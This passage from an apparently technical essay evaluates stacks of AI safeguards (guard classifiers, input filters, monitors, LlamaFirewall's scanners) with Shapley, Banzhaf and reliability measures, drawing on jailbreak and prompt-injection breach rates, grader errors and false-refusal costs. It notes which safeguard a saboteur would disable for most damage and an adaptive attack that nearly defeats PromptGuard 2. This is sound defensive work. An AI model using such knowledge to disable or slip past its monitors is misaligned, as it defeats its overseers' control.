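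To explain the difference, Wang and Jia defined a safety margin for pairs of players in which one contributes at least $\tau$ more than the other, on average, at every coalition size. The margin is the smallest total disturbance to the coalitions' values that could reverse the order of such a pair. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues, a family of measures that includes Shapley and leave-one-out. Rankings from an index that weights coalitions unequally are easier to reverse, because a disturbance can concentrate on the coalitions with the most weight.

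For seven players, the formulas give margins of $\tau$ for leave-one-out, $3.7\tau$ for Shapley and $5.7\tau$ for Banzhaf. With 20 players, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins would be about $13\tau$ and $512\tau$. Banzhaf's advantage over Shapley is therefore modest in a guard stack but very large in a large training set. The guarantee also doesn't cover the hardest comparisons, because it requires one player to be ahead at every coalition size. In the ten-attack log, the input filter and the monitor don't meet this condition, since the filter is ahead only when the output classifier is off.

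When Wang and Jia used Banzhaf and Shapley values to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did better on eight of 13 datasets, worse on four and equally well on one. Later work has extended the method to weighted Banzhaf values, in which a player's chance of joining a coalition need not be one half. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) adapts it to a simple classifier that labels an item using the labels of the most similar examples.

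### Controls for luck and grading errors

Two runs of the attack search against the bare model aren't enough to show how much its results vary by chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs on Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.504 across behaviours, and no pair of safeguards had a higher one. A third run had correlations of only 0.237 and 0.171 with the first two, so 0.504 could no longer serve as a benchmark and the conclusion based on it no longer held.

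Each search also needs its own random seed, the number that determines its random choices. In an earlier version of the study, safeguards that neither blocked anything nor changed the search's objective shared a random sequence. The program therefore repeated the same search for each of them, which made their failures look far more alike than they were.

Grading is another source of error. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. In 4.7% of cases, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed when it graded the same answer a second time. They therefore had the model grade each distinct answer five times, took the majority verdict, and gave identical answers the same label. This removes inconsistency but not bias. Two different graders agreed on only 78% to 87% of a sample of Vicuna's answers. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers,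 most of them chosen because they had been hard for the grader to judge, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels.

If a grader's error rates are the same in every configuration, its errors shrink all the scores by the same proportion and don't change the ranking. For example, a grader that misses 10% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones reduces every difference between breach rates by 15%. Running more attempts won't correct this. Error rates that vary between configurations can change the ranking.

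The grader's refusals were an error of this second kind. It sometimes declined to judge an answer, usually when the attack had succeeded. Counting these cases as failed attacks would have lowered the bare Vicuna model's breach rate from 74% to 66%. The breach rate with only the guard classifier added would have stayed at 3%, because the grader never declined in that configuration. The classifier's solo contribution would therefore have fallen from 71 points to 63, even though its performance was unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second grader to settle these cases.

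### Two-player games from published figures

No published set of breach rates covers all 128 configurations of a seven-safeguard stack, but four rates are enough for a game with two players. On Vicuna, we can treat the guard classifier as one player and the other six safeguards as a bloc that is either all on or all off. The breach rates are 0.74 with nothing on, 0.03 with the guard classifier, 0.573 with the other six and 0.023 with all seven. With two players, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same:

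$$\phi_{\text{guard}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.74 - 0.03) + (0.573 - 0.023)\right] = 0.63$$

$$\phi_{\text{six}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.74 - 0.573) + (0.03 - 0.023)\right] = 0.087$$

Each value has a standard error of about 0.02 if the 300 attempts per configuration are independent, so chance can't explain the gap between the values. The guard classifier provides about seven times as much protection against this attacker as the other six safeguards combined.

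On the log scale, the two players hardly interact. The guard classifier divides the breach rate by about 25 whether or not the other six safeguards are on, and those six divide it by about 1.3 whether or not the guard classifier is on. Independent failures would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because only nine attempts succeeded when only the guard classifier was on, and only seven succeeded against the full stack.

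The same calculation for Llama-2 uses breach rates of 0.147, 0.013, 0.063 and 0. It gives the guard classifier about 0.10 and the other six together about 0.05. The ratio falls from seven to two, partly because the priming prompt works much better on Llama-2. These values are probably too low, since the search against bare Llama-2 missed many attacks that would have worked.

Meta has published a similar set of figures for two safeguards in its product LlamaFirewall, a group of scanners that protect AI agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks incoming text, and AlignmentCheck is a language model that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. Meta tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, so the figures don't cover jailbreaks. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025)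 lists all four rates.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Neither scanner | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

PromptGuard 2 lowers the rate by 10.1 points alone and by 1.15 when AlignmentCheck is on, which average to a value of 5.6 points. AlignmentCheck lowers it by 14.7 points alone and by 5.75 when PromptGuard 2 is on, which average to 10.2. The scanners overlap slightly. If they had failed independently, only 1.2% of attacks would have got past both.

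All four rates must come from the same experiment. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's results, also gives 3.3% for PromptGuard 2, from a separate AgentDojo comparison with rival classifiers. Using that instead of 7.5% would put the two scanners almost level, at 7.7 and 8.1 points. PromptGuard 2 did much worse under an adaptive attack reported in *ROPE* (2026), where it reduced the success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent only from 52.5% to 49.7%.

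### Shapley values for attacks

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (July 2026) provides the closest example of estimating such an index from a limited number of experiments with language models. In its game, the players are kinds of attack, and the value of a set of attacks is how safe a model becomes when a defender trains it on examples of them or puts those examples in the prompt as demonstrations. The paper calls an attack's Shapley value its AttackSHAP score.

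Ten kinds of attack have 1,024 subsets, and measuring each one means building and testing another defended model. The researchers measured 300 subsets for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained a program on 200 of these to predict a subset's value, then tested it on the other 100. The predicted and measured values had a rank correlation of 0.92, and training on 150 subsets worked just as well. They could then calculate Shapley values using predictions for the subsets they hadn't measured. Checking these against exact values would have required all 1,024 measurements, so they tested the method's accuracy on artificial games with 20 players instead. A stack of seven safeguards has only 128 subsets, fewer than the 200 used for training, but the approach could save work in a stack of ten or more.

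In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, an attack's success rate correlated only weakly with its value for defence (rank correlation 0.215). Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model but were the second most useful of the ten kinds of attack as demonstrations. The most successful kind, which worked 62% of the time, ranked seventh.

The attacks with the highest individual scores also didn't form the best combination. In the artificial games, choosing the three attacks with the highest exact Shapley values achieved 61% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Adding attacks one at a time, each time picking the one that raised the measured value most, achieved 85%.

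## Which decisions can such a ranking support?

Most decisions about a guard stack are choices between known configurations. To decide whether to drop an input filter, an operator can compare the breach rates with and without it, and doesn't need an average over other configurations. An index is more useful when the operator doesn't know which configuration will be running, or when several teams must share the credit for one result.

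The table matches common decisions with measures. The last column gives the answers for the ten-attack log, where an input filter I, an output classifier O and a monitor M catch overlapping sets of attacks.

| Decision | Suitable measure | Answer for the ten-attack log |
|---|---|---|
| Install a first safeguard | Solo contribution | O, which blocks 9 |
| Remove one safeguard from the full stack | Leave-one-out contribution | I, whose removal costs nothing |
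| Share credit or cost | Shapley value | O 5.67, I 2.67, M 1.67 |
| Plan for outages | Banzhaf value with real availabilities | At 99%: O 3.04, M 1.00, I 0.04 |
| Choose two safeguards | Direct comparison of the pairs | O and M, which block all 10 |
| Face an attacker who can use any of the ten attacks | Worst case over attacks | O and M are both indispensable |

Nuclear engineers have long ranked the parts of power plants by importance. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that decisions are best judged by their effect on overall risk, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. It accepted importance rankings where that effect is hard to calculate, for example in deciding which parts of a plant need special treatment.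 The equivalent for a guard stack might be deciding which safeguards to retest most often or repair first. But an operator who can measure breach rates can usually calculate the effect of adding or dropping a safeguard directly.

### Removing, adding and strengthening a layer

The leave-one-out contribution supports decisions about removing one safeguard at a time. The committee warned that individually unimportant parts may be important as a group, as with filter A and its exact copy B in the earlier example. An operator who wants to remove several safeguards should therefore measure the contributions again after each removal.

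The solo contribution is the right measure for choosing a first safeguard. For a later addition, the operator should count the extra attacks that the existing stack would block with the new safeguard added.

Deciding which safeguard to improve is harder. In work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Davis, Denning and Saltos distinguish a feature's risk achievement worth, which is its importance in keeping risk at its present level, from its risk reduction worth, which is its importance in reducing risk further. In a guard stack, the leave-one-out contribution measures a safeguard's risk achievement worth. If we measured risk reduction worth by supposing that a safeguard became perfect, all the safeguards would tie, because under the one-block rule a perfect version of any of them would stop every attack.

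The Banzhaf and Shapley values don't help with this decision either. An attack that gets through the full stack has an empty catch set, so it adds nothing to any safeguard's score. The operator has to estimate how many of these attacks each safeguard could be improved to catch, and at what cost.

### Planning for outages

Reliability engineers have a measure of importance for systems whose parts sometimes fail. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, trace it to work by Z. W. Birnbaum in 1968. Suppose that each component $i$ works independently with probability $p_i$, and that the whole system works with probability $h(p_1, \ldots, p_n)$. The Birnbaum importance of component $i$ is

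$$B_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial p_i} = h(\text{with } p_i = 1) - h(\text{with } p_i = 0)$$

The function $h$ is the same as Owen's multilinear extension. Marichal and Mathonet note that the Banzhaf value is the Birnbaum importance when every component works with probability 1/2. Engineers use this version, called structural importance, when they know a system's design but not how reliable its components are. If they know both, they use the actual probabilities.

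For the ten-attack log, the "system" is the stack's defence against each attack, and $p$ is each safeguard's availability (the share of time it is on). Adding the Birnbaum importances over the ten attacks gives the following scores.

| Availability | I | O | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Banzhaf) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.125 | 4.125 | 1.125 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 3.04 | 1.00 |
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

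As before, the input filter and the monitor swap ranks at 75% availability. At 99%, the monitor adds about 25 times as many blocks as the input filter, and the ranking matches the leave-one-out ranking. This is the strongest argument against the one-half weighting for a stack that is nearly always fully on. The other two safeguards are then both on 98% of the time, but the Banzhaf value gives that configuration a weight of only 25%.

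If the input filter and the monitor are equally available, their ranking depends only on the output classifier. They get equal credit for the two attacks that all three safeguards catch. On the other attacks, the monitor adds one block and the input filter adds $4(1 - p_O)$, where $p_O$ is the output classifier's availability. If the output classifier is on only 60% of the time, perhaps during testing, the input filter adds 1.6 blocks and ranks above the monitor, even if both are always on.

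An operator can also avoid choosing between them. The input filter blocks nothing extra while the output classifier is on, so the operator could keep the filter on standby and switch it on during a classifier outage. With only the monitor left, 70% of the logged attacks would succeed, and the input filter would cut this to 30%. The operator could see this option in the individual breach rates but not in any of the rankings.

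Ranking components by minimal cuts needs no availability figures. A cut is a set of components whose joint failure brings the system down, and it is minimal if every member is necessary. *An Importance Ranking for System Components Based upon Cuts* concludes that this approach has distinct advantages when components are highly reliable. In a guard stack, the only minimal cut for an attack is its catch set. If each safeguard is independently off 1% of the time, an attack that only one safeguard can catch gets through 1% of the time, while one that two can catch gets through 0.01%.

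An operator can therefore rank safeguards by the number of attacks that each catches alone, and break ties by the number that each catches with one other safeguard. This puts O first, M second and I third. The tie-break also ranks filter A and its copy B above a filter that catches nothing, whereas leave-one-out ties all three.

### Repairs, sabotage and shared servers

The importance of a safeguard also depends on whether the ranking is for a defender or a saboteur. In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) distinguish a defender, who wants to know what would happen if a component never failed, from a saboteur, who wants to know what would happen if it were broken. If failures are independent, the defender's measure is the component's Birnbaum importance times the probability that it has failed, and the saboteur's is the Birnbaum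 importance times the probability that it is working.

Suppose O is available 99.9% of the time, I 99% and M 95%. Making the monitor fully reliable would stop about 0.05 more attacks out of ten, while doing the same for the output classifier would stop only 0.003 more, so the defender should fix the monitor first. A saboteur would do more damage by disabling the output classifier, which would let through about three more attacks out of ten, compared with about one for the monitor.

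Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip warn that assuming independent failures may severely limit a model's accuracy, because complex systems often fail from a common cause. If each safeguard in the ten-attack log is down 1% of the time and the outages are independent, 0.4% of attacks get through. If the input filter and output classifier instead run on one server and are always down together, the figure doubles to 0.8%, and the input filter is useless as a backup. The ranking should therefore include the server too, since losing it while all other safeguards are on would let through seven of the ten attacks, more than twice as many as losing the output classifier alone.

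In reliability, the Shapley value is also the probability that a given component's failure brings the system down, if components fail one at a time in a random order and nobody repairs them. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip show that repairs can change this probability. Their example has the same structure as the committee with weights 2, 1 and 1, where the largest member has a Shapley value of 2/3. With repairs, the equivalent component causes about half of all system failures if components are rarely down, and nearly all of them if components are usually down. Most operators would repair a failed safeguard quickly, so for them the Shapley value poorly predicts which outage will let an attack through.

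### Choosing a set by rank

An operator who can afford only some of the available safeguards might be tempted to pick those with the highest scores. Zhu and Başar propose this for intrusion detection. If library $i$ has score $\phi_i$ and cost $c_i$, and the budget is $C_0$, they solve

$$\max_{z} \sum_i z_i \phi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i c_i \leq C_0$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the operator loads the library and 0 otherwise. This is a knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. It treats the value of a set as the sum of its members' scores. For a guard stack, that is right only if no two safeguards catch the same attack.

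In the two-route example, X and Y score 0.4 each for catching the same 80% of logged attacks, and Z scores 0.2 for catching the rest. If the operator can use only two safeguards, the knapsack solution is X and Y, which together stop 80% of logged attacks. X and Z would stop all logged attacks, even though their total score is 0.6 instead of 0.8.

Ranking the safeguards by leave-one-out contribution would put Z first and lead the operator to the right pair. But an operator who could afford only one safeguard and chose by this ranking would pick Z, which stops 20% of attacks, when either X or Y would stop 80%.

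The problem is more general than this example. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied using Shapley values to choose training examples for a machine-learning model. They prove that if we know only the players' Shapley values and assume nothing about the game, no method of comparing two sets of players can guarantee better results than random guessing. They extend the result to the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. The scores leave out too much because, for a stack of seven safeguards, an index reduces the values of 127 non-empty configurations to seven numbers.

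Their illustration also applies to a guard stack. If each of three safeguards catches a different third of all attacks, each scores 1/3 under both indices, and any pair stops two thirds. Now suppose safeguards 1 and 2 both catch the same two thirds, and safeguard 3 catches the rest. Each still scores 1/3, but safeguards 1 and 3 together stop every attack, while 1 and 2 together stop only two thirds.

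Choosing safeguards by rank works in some cases. Wang and colleagues prove that the players with the highest Shapley values form the best set of a given size if swapping a member of that set for an outsider never raises a coalition's value. Against the prompt search on Vicuna, a set containing only the guard classifier would meet this condition if adding safeguards never raised the breach rate, because no combination of the other safeguards came close to its protection.

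Ranking by Shapley value also works if a coalition's value is an increasing function of the sum of fixed individual scores, as it is when safeguards fail independently. But an operator could then pick the safeguards with the lowest miss rates without computing Shapley values. The indices are supposed to improve on solo tests when safeguards overlap in more complicated ways, but choosing by rank becomes unreliable in those cases.

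### Choosing a set directly

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failure to two causes. A single score doesn't show which tasks a training example helps with, and adding up scores ignores what the examples already chosen contribute. The highest-scoring examples may therefore duplicate one another. They instead calculate separate scores for simpler tasks, such as classifying a single test item correctly, and combine them so that further help with a task counts for less. They then add examples one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the combined score.

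A log of catch sets already separates the attacks in this way. The operator can start with the safeguard that blocks the most attacks, then repeatedly add the one that blocks the most of those remaining. In the two-route example, this selects X or Y first and Z second. With ten safeguards or fewer, the operator can check every possible set of safeguards.

Suppose that, in the ten-attack log, the input filter costs 1 unit to run, the output classifier costs 4 and the monitor costs 2.

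| Budget | Set with the highest total Shapley score | Attacks blocked | Best set | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 6 | I | 6 |
| 3 | I and M | 7 | I and M | 7 |
| 4 | O | 9 | O | 9 |
| 5 | I and O | 9 | O (cost 4) | 9 |
| 6 | I and O | 9 | O and M | 10 |
| 7 | I, O and M | 10 | O and M (cost 6) | 10 |

The input filter belongs in the best set of safeguards at budgets of 1 to 3 units, but not at larger budgets. Its Shapley score is the same at every budget, so the score can't show when the filter stops being worth including.

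A list of the best sets at each cost is called a Pareto frontier. *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) describes CySecTool, a program that draws this frontier for computer networks. In a case study of an industrial control system, the calculation took about 10 to 18 seconds on ordinary laptop processors.

### Preparing for the worst case

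CySecTool assumes that the attacker will take the most promising route left open. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, state the same kind of problem formally. If $S$ is the set of security controls that the defender buys, $B$ is the budget and $p_e(S)$ is the attacker's chance of completing step $e$, the defender solves

$$\min_{S:\ \text{cost}(S) \leq B} \; \max_{\pi} \; \prod_{e \in \pi} p_e(S)$$

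where $\pi$ ranges over the attacker's possible paths to the target. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which standard optimisation software can handle. Malacaria and Zhang report that a solver based on this method typically takes less than four minutes for networks with 20,000 nodes.

Buczkowski and colleagues give a small example with four controls and a budget that covers two of them. Control c3 cuts the attacker's chance of success to 10% on the steps it protects, and c4 cuts it to 20% on its own steps. Choosing c3 and c4 leaves one path completely open, so the attacker always succeeds. Replacing c4 with c2 limits the attacker's chance of success to 20%.

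For a guard stack, the defender would choose the affordable configuration with the lowest breach rate against its most successful known attack. The network formula assumes that controls work independently, which learned classifiers often don't, so measuring each configuration's breach rate is safer.

The worst-case rule can fail to distinguish between safeguards when the budget is small. If the defender in the two-route example can afford only one safeguard, an attacker who can switch routes succeeds whichever one the defender buys, so the rule ranks all three equally. If some attackers can't switch, X or Y would stop more of them, and the operator can break the tie using the average over logged attacks.

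An operator might also ask a language model to choose the set. Malacaria and Zhang found that models often came close to the best choice when given an explicit map of the attack. But the models were poor judges of other people's choices, and rated a bad set of controls much more highly when it was labelled "optimal".

### A second score for false refusals

A safeguard that refused every request would catch every attack and get the highest possible score on an attack log. The operator therefore needs a second score, calculated from a log of harmless requests.

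Shared refusals can make this score misleading, just as shared catches can. If two filters refuse the same harmless requests, removing only one restores no answers, so the operator must remove or adjust both.

To combine the two scores, the operator has to decide how many false refusals to accept for each attack stopped. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a safeguard scores 5 percentage points on attacks and 0.1 points on harmless requests. In a million requests, its scores correspond to stopping five of the 100 attacks and causing about 1,000 false refusals, or 200 for each attack stopped. That may be acceptable if the attacks could help someone build a biological weapon, but too many if they produce only rude jokes.

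Because both indices are linear, the operator can multiply the score for false refusals by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the score for attacks. But keeping the two scores separate shows the trade-off more clearly. CySecTool, for example, records a control's inconvenience, such as downtime, separately from its price.

### Sharing credit and explaining a choice

The Shapley value is most useful when an operator has already chosen the safeguards and needs to divide something, such as a bonus for blocked attacks, among the people responsible for them. If one vendor supplies several safeguards, the operator should treat them as a single player so the vendor can't earn more by splitting a filter into copies.

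An index can also help explain a choice to people who will not read a table of configurations. In *Explainable Security Investment*, Ho, Zhang and Brucker (2026) argue that good methods already exist for finding the best cybersecurity investments, but that the results are hard to explain to non-technical decision-makers. They see the Shapley value as a natural measure of what each security control contributes. However, they found that when contribution is defined as risk reduction, the Shapley value tends to give negative attributions in undesirable situations.

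The negative numbers appear in the Harsanyi dividends, which measure what a group of players adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller groups. As *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members. For two independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks, the pair's dividend is the same as the interaction index calculated earlier,

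$$0.99 - 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.81$$

although adding either safeguard to the other cuts breaches by a factor of ten. If safeguards only block, their Shapley values can never be negative. But a manager who saw the −0.81 might conclude that the two safeguards interfere with each other.

Ho and colleagues propose a different measure, built from two factors that capture each control's marginal impact. It guarantees a non-negative dividend when combining groups of controls greatly increases security. They also give a much faster approximation that loses little explanatory value. For a guard stack, the log scale already solves part of the problem, because it gives independent safeguards a dividend of zero.

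The best argument for the Banzhaf and Shapley values is that they can reflect both redundancy and backup value in a single number. When the operator installs B, the copy of filter A, A's solo contribution stays at 80 and its leave-one-out contribution falls from 80 to 0. A's Banzhaf and Shapley values both fall from 80 to 40, so A loses credit for the overlap but keeps some for its value as a backup. But a filter that was the only one to catch 40 attacks would also score 40, so the operator should report the solo and leave-one-out contributions as well.
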